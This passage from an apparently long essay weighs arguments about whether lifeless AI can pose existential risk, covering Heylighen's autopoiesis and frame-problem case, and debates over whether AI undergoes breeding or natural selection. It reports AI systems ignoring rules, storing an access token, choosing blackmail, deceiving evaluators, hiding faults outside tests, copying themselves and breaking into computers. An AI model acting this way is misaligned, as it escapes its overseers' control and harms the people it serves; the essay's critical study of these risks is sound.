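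But the results don't show that the obstacle is permanent, or that it has anything to do with being alive. There were only two papers, and the graders knew AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research, and developers have released stronger models since. When they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared, but that agent did find a suitable set of real-world data. In earlier trial runs, Opus 4.8 had worked without extended reasoning and produced much worse papers. Jaeger says general intelligence is a matter of organization, not scale, but the papers clearly improved when the same kind of algorithm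 computed for longer, though they still fell short.

Even if Jaeger is right that algorithms will always be weaker at ill-defined problems, many dangerous tasks are well-defined. Someone trying to break into a computer network, for example, can tell whether they succeeded. Poor judgment can also make a capable system less safe. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, but the agents acknowledged explicit rules about how to spend their time and later ignored them. In one run, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project files.

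## Francis Heylighen on autopoiesis and existential risk

Jaeger argued from autopoiesis, the way cells make themselves, that algorithms can't be agents. Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, starts from the same biology but argues directly against the scenario in which AI wipes out humanity. His August 2026 paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the fullest recent argument from autopoiesis that nobody needs to fear rogue AI.

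In the paper, Heylighen makes two separate arguments. The first is that AI produces things for others and takes its goals from users, so it has no drive to dominate anyone. The second is that the limits of computation prevent any machine from examining everything that bears on a large real-world goal, which he says refutes both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. He intends the second argument to hold even if a company deliberately built an AI to pursue only one goal.

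### How organisms get their values

Heylighen defines values broadly as systematic preferences. A river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself, whereas a thirsty animal will travel far to find water. He attributes the difference to natural selection. Organisms that did not act to keep themselves alive died out, and the survivors passed on tendencies that favor survival, growth and reproduction.

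To explain how animals internalize the demands of natural selection, he uses an idea from the American social psychologist Donald Campbell. Suppose an animal bites into a poisonous berry. If it swallows the berry, it dies, and natural selection has removed one animal that eats such berries. If the berry tastes bitter, the animal spits it out and lives. Campbell called a mechanism like this sense of taste a vicarious selector, because it selects in place of natural selection, rejecting a bad action before that action can kill the animal. Learning can work the same way. The preface to Evolution and Cognition (1997), a journal issue in Campbell's memory, quotes two of his admirers as saying that natural selection shaped feelings of reward and punishment so that animals mostly learn useful behavior.

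Vicarious selectors also build on one another. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can recognize a thorn bush and imagine the pain will walk around it. Principia Cybernetica's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes this as a nested hierarchy, in which higher selectors choose among the lower ones. For humans, Heylighen adds beliefs, reasoning and social norms to the hierarchy. He stresses that nothing in it combines all the considerations into one score. Hunger and the wish to lose weight both influence what a person eats, and which one wins depends on the situation.

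A vicarious selector is a stand-in for fitness, so it can fail in the same way as a badly chosen training measure. Some poisonous fruit tastes sweet, for example. But animals that systematically make such mistakes die out, and over billions of years evolution has added more and more checks. A programmer's formula has no such history, which is one reason Heylighen thinks programmers will never capture human values in one.

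A vicarious selector doesn't have to be alive. *Vicarious Selectors* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 1992) gives the example of a crystal, which acts as a template for stable arrangements of molecules and so speeds up a selection that would have happened anyway. In the 2026 paper, Heylighen also counts reinforcement learning as vicarious selection, and he describes how a language model selects its next word in the same terms. He therefore accepts that machines have the selecting mechanism, and denies only that they have the drive behind it.

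Heylighen says that organisms have inherent values, while AI has "acquired preferences" that come from human text and feedback. An organism's values operate constantly because they regulate the processes that keep it alive. A model's preferences operate only when it responds to input, and he thinks they lack the persistence of biological values. But an acquired preference can give a system a functional goal.

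### Why Heylighen expects AI to be submissive

Heylighen's first case begins with Maturana and Varela's term "allopoietic", for a machine that produces something other than itself. He adds "allotelic", for a system whose goals come from outside. A language model may set itself subordinate goals, such as finding a source for a report, but they all serve the user's request.

Like LeCun and Zador, he traces the desire for power to natural selection, which AI never went through. He adds that people instead selected the AI systems they found useful, a process that *The Selfish Machine* compares to domestication. He expects this selection to make AI submissive and even inclined to flatter its users.

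This is a good reason not to expect an AI to want power for its own sake. But Heylighen's evidence that AI is submissive also shows how selection for usefulness can go wrong. He reports that chatbots have encouraged unhealthy lines of thought in people, some of whom became psychotic or killed themselves. Their approval was no longer a good measure of whether the chatbot was helping them, yet approval is a large part of what training and the market reward. This is the same failure as reward hacking, and it can happen even if the AI isn't selfish.

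Heylighen also says that if the electricity failed, an AI would stop without doing anything to restore it. The supply of energy, he writes, plays no role in the AI's decisions. That is true of a chatbot answering a question about history. But suppose an AI agent is managing a company's servers and reads a message saying that its own server will shut down at midnight, when its task will be only half finished. The electricity supply is now part of the text the agent responds to and matters to its task, and the agent may be able to do something about it. Whether it does depends on how developers trained it and what access they gave it, not only on whether it has a metabolism.

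His observation that language models are inactive between inputs has a similar limit. It applies to a chatbot waiting for its user, but in an AI agent, a simple program can keep feeding the model the results of its last action, so the agent can work for days without further human input.

Heylighen recognizes that his first argument is incomplete. He calls the development of instrumental goals by a language model "a more general and potentially fatal problem". An AI with no desire for power could still seek it because it helps with a task, which is what Bostrom and Omohundro feared. Heylighen responds to them by appealing to the frame problem.

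### The frame problem and two very large numbers

The frame problem began in 1969 as a technical difficulty in programming with logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a program that has two rules: painting an object changes its color, and moving an object changes its position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved into the garden, the program can't conclude that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object preserves its color. Programmers could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but a world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 of them. Logicians have since found shorter ways to express that most things stay the same, and have more or less solved this version of the problem.

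Philosophers made the problem much wider by asking how a machine could work out what is relevant at all. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead. A programmer could write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the robot would need further rules to recognize the context, and it is hard to see where these would end.

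Heylighen presents the problem mainly through the number of possibilities. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and he assumes about 60 turns in a game. The number of possible sequences is therefore 30 multiplied by itself 60 times:

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

This is more than the number of particles in the universe. His second example is a language model's answer to a prompt. If the answer is 500 words long and the model chooses each word from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible answers is:

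10,000^500 = (10^4)^500 = 10^2000

Both calculations are correct, but the second is an underestimate. Many models choose from about ten times as many words and word fragments, which would give 10^2500. Faster computers would not help. If each of the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe had checked a billion billion answers every second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 4 × 10^115 answers, a negligible fraction of 10^2000.

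Heylighen concludes that an AI with one overriding goal could never work out the best way to reach it. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have to prepare for hurricanes, rust, termites, computer viruses, nesting birds and meteorites, as well as people. It would need strategies against each obstacle and would have to check how the strategies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but leads to rust. He considers "elimination of all possible obstacles" a goal that nothing can achieve, however intelligent.

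According to Heylighen, real intelligence avoids this explosion by using values to filter out almost everything before considering it. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together for this purpose. Language models learn both together from human text. He argues that if every intelligence needs such a filter, nobody can separate intelligence from values as the orthogonality thesis requires.

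### Chess programs win without examining every game

The chess calculation shows that nothing can play chess by examining every game, yet chess programs beat every human player. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, describe how programs avoid this exhaustive search. Deep Blue used alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has found that its first possible move leads at worst to an even position. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that would make it lose its queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies.

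If each side has 30 possible moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead for both players produces 30^6, or 729 million, final positions. With alpha-beta pruning, the program has to evaluate only 53,999 of them if it considers the best moves first. It scores those positions with its evaluation function and doesn't look any further. AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, used neural networks both to suggest promising moves and to judge positions. Later versions learned without any human games.

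The impossibility of exhaustive search therefore doesn't prevent a machine from pursuing a goal competently, though it usually means the machine can't be sure its plan is the best one. Heylighen acknowledges that shortcuts, or heuristics, can avoid the need for such a search, but he points out that they tend to depend on the problem. For example, a rule for judging pawn structures in chess doesn't help with running a factory.

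John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto whose work Heylighen relies on, gives a different answer in *Ep. 27 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis Problem Formulation*, a lecture that uses the same chess calculation. He expects the objection that many of the 30 moves are stupid, and replies that he can't take the ability to ignore them for granted because that ability is the intelligence he wants to explain. He calls it relevance realization.

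Vervaeke's question is a good one, but chess can't fully answer it. Chess is what Jaeger calls a small world, because its rules fix what can be relevant. A chess program has to deal with an explosion of possibilities but hardly any of the frame problem as philosophers understand it, so its success doesn't show that a machine could cope with an open world.

Language models are a better test. Heylighen himself says they have "side-stepped" the frame problem. A model writing a 500-word answer scores the possible next words, picks one, and repeats this 500 times. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it computes 5 million scores instead of scoring all 10^2000 possible answers. It can choose words well because it has learned from a lot of text which earlier words matter in a given context.

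Vervaeke and Jaeger disagree. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, they and three colleagues argue that relevance depends on an organism's own goals and needs. The thickness of water, for example, matters to a tiny paramecium, which has to drill its way through, but barely to a porpoise, which needs a streamlined body. They conclude that something that truly wants nothing cannot realize what is relevant, and that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem. Heylighen cites the paper in support, but if algorithms never deal with relevance, his explanation of how language models work fails. If he is right, a lifeless system can pick out what is relevant without having an organism's needs. The way models keep track of a long conversation favors Heylighen here, though it makes his inference from relevance to safety harder to defend.

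### Does a filter have to be humane?

Heylighen's argument against orthogonality uses "values" to mean both criteria for judging progress and ethical principles. A chess engine's evaluation function is a value-based filter in his sense, because the program uses it to choose which positions to examine further, but it contains no ethics. Any intelligent system may need some way to judge its progress toward a goal, but that goal can be checkmate, paperclips or human welfare.

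People can filter out what is irrelevant in the open world and still do harm. Heylighen mentions would-be Roman emperors as examples of the drive for power. A man who plotted to become emperor worked out which guards to bribe without listing everything that might stop him. Heylighen could reply that this ambition came from natural selection, which AI has not undergone, but that would repeat his first argument. The frame problem did not stop the plotter, so it doesn't give a second, independent reason to think that a machine with a harmful goal would fail.

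Instrumental convergence doesn't require a complete list of obstacles either. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot has to recognize only one, the human who may switch it off. People lock their front doors without first considering every possible burglar, and even though locks can't protect a house from everything. Bostrom's argument only requires a system to notice some obvious ways of making success more likely, even if it doesn't find the best plan.

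The large numbers do weaken some fears about AI. If Heylighen is right, no AI could make itself unbeatable by planning for everything. He adds that more computing power helps mostly with well-structured problems such as proving theorems, and much less with markets, the weather and society, where reliable information is limited. No system could predict exactly which person will commit a crime and when. This may limit how far an AI could outthink people in politics or war, but many harmful actions, such as copying a password, don't depend on such forecasts.

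The same limits apply to the people trying to control AI. If a model can give 10^2000 different 500-word answers, no developer can check them all before releasing it. Testers have to guess which situations are relevant, so they can miss an important one.

### Are plausible steps ethical steps?

Heylighen makes a further argument specific to language models, which learn to predict words from human writing. He argues that most writers want to be acceptable to their readers, so they condemn murder and theft and recommend better ways to achieve things. In his example, a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" may call it evil or morally wrong, but is practically certain not to call it a type of motor sport.

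Heylighen applies this to every step of a plan. He says a language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would gather what it has learned about wire, machines and production. Even if it found a way to make paperclips from living tissue, he says, the probability that it would propose using people is zero. In his account, it selects each step for its plausibility by a broad set of learned human standards, never on the basis of the final goal alone.

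This implies that a language model working toward a goal should not choose deception, blackmail or sabotage, even when one of them would work best, unless somebody has steered it toward harm. Researchers have tested this prediction by giving models a goal, an obstacle and a harmful way around it. Everyday experience supports part of the prediction, since chatbots give decent answers to most ordinary questions, and someone who asks for help building a paperclip factory has little reason to expect a proposal to use human flesh.

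But plausibility depends on context, as Heylighen emphasizes. People have also written thrillers, histories of coups and accounts of trials. To use invented numbers, suppose blackmail is the next step in one plan out of 100,000 across all human writing. Among stories in which a character is about to lose her job and has just found a compromising letter, it might be the next step in one out of ten. A model that predicts text well has to learn both figures, and the second will matter more if the model is in a similar situation while working through somebody's email. Heylighen allows one exception in his paperclip example, for a model trained on commentaries on Bostrom's original thought experiment, but models have also been trained on many other stories about dangerous AI.

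An improbable step can also become likely over a long task. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a harmful shortcut at each decision, and its decisions are independent, the probability that it takes at least one in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. This matters more for a company that runs thousands of agents around the clock than for a person who asks a chatbot a few questions a week.

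Reinforcement learning can also change the probabilities, so that a model comes to favor steps that few human authors would have written. Suppose a model takes a dishonest shortcut in one of every 1,000 attempts, the shortcut earns a high score, and each round of training makes it 20 percent more likely. After 30 rounds, the model takes the shortcut in about 24 percent of its attempts. Heylighen calls heavy pressure to maximize one measure a bad idea because it would invite reward hacking and make models less flexible. This is sound advice, but his claim that models choose ethical steps holds only as far as developers follow it.

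Heylighen's argument against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis has a more basic problem. He admits that users can get around a model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. If a model's knowledge and values were inseparable, this should be impossible, because a model that had learned how to make a bomb would also have learned not to tell anyone. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it is compatible with the observation that models trained on human text usually pick up human values too. That observation is still encouraging, because it suggests that developers don't have to instill values from scratch.

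### Blackmail, replication and the work that remains

Heylighen accepts that AI can do harm by helping its users. Some users are criminals or terrorists who want help with a bomb, a blackmail note or a break-in, and he wants developers to train models to refuse such requests. He calls these protections guardrails.

In his other example, a user with no bad intentions is about to lose her job and asks an AI for help. The AI looks for incriminating information about her boss so that it can blackmail him into keeping her. Heylighen says guardrails can prevent this too, at least where the wrongdoing is as obvious as blackmail. But the example is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere that unethical continuations are so improbable that a language model "will simply not make them". Here the model chooses a harmful means because it serves the goal, as one would expect from instrumental convergence,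 and stopping it takes extra training.

He is optimistic about that training. He cites evidence that models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general, and points out that they are easier to monitor and retrain than people. These are real advantages, but a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong may still choose it in the middle of a long task, so developers have to examine what agents do as well as what they say about ethics. For Heylighen's example, developers would give the agent access to the boss's messages in a test and record every step it takes, since the user might see only that she had kept her job. Subtler cases, such as an agent that leaves an awkward fact out of a report, need the same testing and are harder to write rules for.

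Heylighen's second concession is that if people let AI agents replicate, and the copies vary, selection could begin to favor whichever agents spread best. These agents might evolve values that conflict with human ones, and might compete with people for electricity. He compares them to computer viruses made more dangerous by intelligence, and thinks people probably shouldn't give AI agents the ability to replicate. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, similarly considers biological-style agency emerging in digital systems a more plausible threat than runaway intelligence.

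Heylighen describes this danger as AI acquiring "a form of autopoietic fitness", but a program that copies itself onto other people's computers doesn't produce its own parts as a cell does. It would still depend on chips and power stations that people built. If such a program could evolve dangerous values, selection could create the danger without autopoiesis in the strict sense. Keeping AI lifeless would then not be enough to prevent it, and developers would need to restrict where agents can copy themselves and detect unauthorized copies.

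If Heylighen is right, nobody needs to search language models for an innate drive for power or protect them from suffering. Developers would still have to stop models from flattering users into delusion, make guardrails withstand jailbreaks, and find out what methods an agent will use when they give it only a goal. He considers aligning AI "not intrinsically more difficult" than creating it was. But engineers created language models through decades of failed attempts that did little damage, and they might not get as many attempts at aligning an agent that can act on its own mistakes.

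## The dispute over whether AI evolves by breeding or by natural selection

Heylighen, LeCun and Zador all expect AI to lack a drive for power because it never went through natural selection. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between countries will subject AI to natural selection. If he is right, evolutionary biology gives people a reason to fear lifeless machines, since natural selection does not require a metabolism or feelings. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that people breed AI, much as they breed dogs. In 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher objected that the breeders could lose control.

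### Hendrycks on competition and selfishness

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection acts on any population in which:

1. individuals differ from one another (variation),
2. offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and
3. some kinds survive and multiply more than others (differential success).

Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic meet all three conditions. Some resist the drug better than others, their offspring inherit this resistance, and the resistant bacteria multiply while the rest die. Hendrycks thinks AI meets them too. Companies offer many different systems, developers build new ones by modifying or imitating old ones, and customers abandon those that perform badly.

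Hendrycks then predicts which systems will spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival only tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them. Agents that their owners find hard to switch off will also stay in use longer. He calls such systems selfish because their behavior helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. In a passage that *The Selfish Machine* quotes, he expects successful agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". They could also change quickly, because a new generation of software can take minutes instead of decades.

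The step from selection to selfishness is harder to defend than the three conditions. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the standard equation for how selection changes a trait, known as the Price equation. If offspring are exactly like their parents, it reduces to:

change in the average of z = Cov(f / f̄, z)

Here z is the trait, f is the number of copies an individual leaves, and f̄ is the average of f. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. Suppose half of all AI systems are pushy (z = 1) and half are docile (z = 0). If customers copy each docile system three times and each pushy one once, the covariance is −0.25, and the pushy share falls from 50 to 25 percent. If the copy numbers are reversed, it rises to 75 percent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases,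 so they can't establish that AI will become selfish. Hendrycks also has to show that people, or the markets they work in, will reward selfish systems.

### Domestication and the condition that AI must not go feral

Boudry and Friederich attack this step in *The Selfish Machine* (Philosophical Studies, 2025). They accept Lewontin's conditions but consider them a bare minimum. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had developed the idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places evolving populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. The dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success.

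AI development is far from typical Darwinian evolution in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from their competitors, so AI lineages mix, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on how much people direct the process. Engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, and they choose which systems to keep.

Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they leave, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet they are often meek, because breeders have selected many kinds for obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or stop those dogs from breeding. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI is domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop and release.

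According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He includes breeding when he argues that AI will undergo natural selection, but means only blind selection when he predicts that AI will be selfish. This criticism is fair, but it leaves open which traits the breeders will choose. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

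Hendrycks's best answer is that competition will push developers toward dangerous systems whatever they prefer. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete, and flying has become much safer. Passengers want to survive, regulators set standards, and an airline with a poor safety record can lose its customers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Competition therefore doesn't have to erode safety, but the comparison is weaker when customers can't see the failures, as when a chatbot pleases its users with flattery that may harm them.

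Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and even its makers don't understand it well. They point out that for most of history, breeders knew nothing about genes either. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. They conclude that ignorance doesn't make selection blind in the way that favors selfishness. That may be true, but breeding can produce something harmful without making it selfish, as it did with the potatoes.

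Their conclusion is narrower than "AI is safe". They explicitly leave out instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on evolution.

Boudry and Friederich also attach the condition that AI must not "go feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. Like Heylighen, they worry that selection could take over if AI systems made varying copies of themselves without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous, because the survivors might seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that a very intelligent AI might instead plan its own successors. That wouldn't be blind selection either, but the plan would be the AI's, and people might not like it.

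### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. The abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, uses the term for AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The full title warns of a new "major transition", a change as large as the step from single cells to many-celled bodies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of these in nearly four billion years.

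Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as in domestication. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting the criteria.

Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that such worlds produce selfish replicators, parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. The programs have no metabolism and care about nothing, so Tierra is direct evidence that selection can produce something like selfish behavior in lifeless code. However, its programs are far simpler than a language model and cannot leave their sandbox.

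Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say some current methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Successful versions can become parents, and because they are better at coding, they may also be better at rewriting agents. Boudry answers that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. No agent reproduces in the wild, so he counts this as breeding, which is correct on the present facts.

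### Boudry's answers to the objections

The most serious objection to comparing AI with dogs and cows is that developers select AI for its ability to think, and people control other animals largely because people think better. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it harder to keep in a field. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for skill for decades, and these now far outplay any grandmaster without being harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't bring a wish to dominate, but weak evidence about agents that can act outside a game. For example, an agent that can get past a broken login page may also be able to get past one meant to keep it out.

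Boudry says a desire for self-preservation must come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In Russell's example of instrumental convergence, a coffee-fetching robot avoids shutdown without any such desire, but Boudry considers the argument weak and speculative.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, so many users and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry considers this a form of breeding done by many people. Thousands of medieval farmers developed crops without a central plan, and the crops diverged because the farmers wanted different things. He argues that varied selection makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. But AI could endanger people even if only some of it became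 selfish. Having more breeders also means more people could release a self-copying agent, by accident or on purpose.

A system can also be selected again after its developer finishes with it. A company may train a model to be docile, but a social media platform may then keep the versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may keep those that evade filters. Boudry agrees that this could do real harm, but he blames human intentions, as with tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that calling such an AI selfish adds little. Still, a platform that wants only attention may end up with users who can't stop using it, so human control over selection doesn't guarantee the result people intended.

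Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say models already deceive people, so breeders can't easily tell which ones are safe. Boudry thinks the models are mostly continuing the kinds of stories they learned from human text. He adds that developers retrain a model when they notice it deceiving people, so deceiving people makes a model less likely to be copied. This should reduce the deception that developers notice.

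### What a test can miss

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that as AI becomes more complex, people will be able to judge it only by its "phenotype", or outward behavior. Rare but catastrophic failures may then escape testing, even if people fully control the breeding.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants of a model. Of these, 900 behave well, 90 misbehave openly, and 10 misbehave only outside tests. A test catches 95 percent of the open misbehavers, and the developer deletes them. On average, 4.5 open misbehavers remain, along with all 10 hidden ones. The hidden share of all misbehavers was 10 / 100, or 10 percent. It is now:

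10 / (10 + 4.5) ≈ 69 percent

The test still cut the share of variants that misbehave from 10 percent to 1.6 percent (14.5 out of 914.5), and it didn't create any hidden misbehavers. But running the same test again would leave about 0.2 open misbehavers and the same 10 hidden ones. The test results would then look almost perfect, although about 1 in 90 of the remaining variants would still misbehave in use. Breeding for good behavior in tests therefore reduces the faults that the tests reveal, but a clean result is weak evidence that other faults are absent.

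This answers part of Boudry and Friederich's reply about deception. They argue that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also say a Darwinian account requires deceptiveness to build up over many generations without the designers counteracting it. But the hidden misbehavers in the example survive a single round of selection, and they can do so without being selfish or deceptive if their fault appears only in situations the test left out.

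The example assumes that there are 10 hidden misbehavers to begin with. If there were none, the same test would produce none. The variants also don't reproduce or change, whereas real developers often retrain a faulty model instead of deleting it, which could help or hurt. If retraining made 80 of the 85.5 caught variants behave well but taught the other 5.5 to behave only during tests, the number of hidden misbehavers would rise from 10 to 15.5. But if the developer monitored the models in use and caught half of the hidden misbehavers, the number would fall from 10 to 5. The example also leaves out how much harm each variant could do.

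In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the July reply, Boudry grants that people will probably have to select AI by its outward behavior and that this carries some risk. He says breeders always worked this way until genetic engineering. But when a developer misses a fault in a model, it may reach millions of users at once, unlike a dangerous trait that a breeder misses in one puppy.

### When breeders reward the wrong trait

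Harris's model covers what might happen to deception over many generations. In it, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. As an invented example, suppose an honest system earns 8 points for real ability, while a less able one earns 7 plus 2 more for misleading its evaluators. The second system's descendants get more computing power, and a system that was both able and misleading would do better still. Harris shows that selection then favors ability and deception together, even if the systems have no prior wish to survive.

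Harris proves that the population approaches the highest score it can reach, provided that the score has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy's descendants are all identical and keep the same score forever. The second condition would fail if evaluators learned to see through the deception and lowered the score, as Boudry expects developers to do. The proof therefore gives more reason to worry about evaluators who stay fooled than about those who learn.

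Harris suggests judging AI by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined task, so that there is no evaluator to flatter. But an objective measure can leave out something people need, as happened in an experiment by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, using a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt.

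Agents in the second market initially wrote about 309 tokens per problem. At that rate, an agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents whose prompts discouraged written working lost money more slowly, so their prompts spread. One surviving prompt began, "You are a silent calculator". After 25 rounds, agents used 160 tokens per problem and their accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 percent, averaged over ten runs. In the market that fined mistakes, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent.

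To check whether rewording the prompts had caused the decline, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. Selection therefore explains the fall in the second market. The agents couldn't have been scheming, because they had no memory and nobody told them the payment rules or how well they were doing.

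The experiment gives both sides some support. Nobody wanted wrong answers, yet a human-written rule produced them, which fits the worry that breeding can go wrong. But selection also made the agents very accurate when the market paid for accuracy, as Boudry's view predicts. The researchers designed the market to show this effect, using one model and one simple task. A customer who checked the sums would soon stop paying for wrong answers, so the result matters most where nobody checks the work.

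### If AI did go feral

Boudry agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that feral AI would be hard to eradicate. Imperfect controls would remove the easy targets and leave the copies best at evading them, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. He also finds it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, accidentally or deliberately.

He expects an arms race to follow, not the end of the world. Hackers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges in a footnote that early humans were an exception, since they drove several large animal species to extinction. He thinks feral AI would be different because it would face tame AI, and he writes that people will need "docile, well-aligned AIs" to hunt it down. His reassurance about feral AI therefore depends on alignment work succeeding.

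A reader's comment on Boudry's essay makes a more hopeful comparison, between feral AI and feral dogs. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI might likewise keep some of its docility, at least at first. How long it would last depends on whether docile copies spread as well as other copies do.

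In their July reply, Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to make copies. They say this behavior isn't yet a result of evolution but could allow evolution to begin. Evolution also requires variation, so most computer viruses, which spread without varying, don't evolve.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a more complete check: whether an agent can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one copy to the next, whether something changes them, whether any pressures favor some versions, and whether the agent has access to outside computers or institutions. An agent that rewrites its own instructions inside a sandbox has some of these properties but lacks outside access. Checking for these properties would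 be more useful to a regulator than deciding whether an AI company as a whole is a breeder or an ecosystem.

The two sides disagree about how much weight to give a danger nobody can measure. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that blocking a technology can also lead to deaths. He blames opposition to nuclear power for thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, for blindness in children. But he is open to regulating AI where the risks are unacceptable.

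Hendrycks sees the broadest risk, because he thinks ordinary competition will produce selfish AI even while people are nominally in charge. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't claim that AI already evolves in the wild, but they fear that breeding could fail and that AI could soon escape it. Boudry and Friederich doubt that markets will make AI selfish. They accept that people could breed AI for harmful purposes and that developers may not understand what they have bred. They also agree that feral AI would be a grave danger, though Boudry doesn't expect it to end humanity. Boudry supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The ban would require controls on what lifeless programs can copy and where.

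## Michael Cannon and Alex Kiefer on whether alignment requires living machines

Boudry expects people to fight feral AI with docile, well-aligned machines. Michael Cannon, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Alex Kiefer, a researcher at Monash University and the AI company VERSES, question how far anyone can align a machine that isn't alive. Both argue that a machine would have to become more like an organism before it could fully share human values. They think alignment research neglects the question of what makes anything matter to a system, but they don't conclude that the research is a waste of time or that AI is harmless.

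### How an organism tells better from worse

Cannon relies on enactivism, the view that mind is grounded in a living body's self-maintenance. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way an organism responds to things according to what they mean for its survival. A woodlouse dries out easily, so damp places matter to it but not to the stone it hides under.

Enactivists usually start from autopoiesis, a cell's continuous production of itself. But in 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis can't explain why some situations are better for an organism than others. Froese and Ziemke (2009) explain the reasoning in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so by this standard alone, everything that doesn't kill the cell is equally good for it. Suppose a cell can survive at any internal salt level from 1 to 10. At 9.9,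 a little more salt would kill it, but it is just as alive as it would be at 5.

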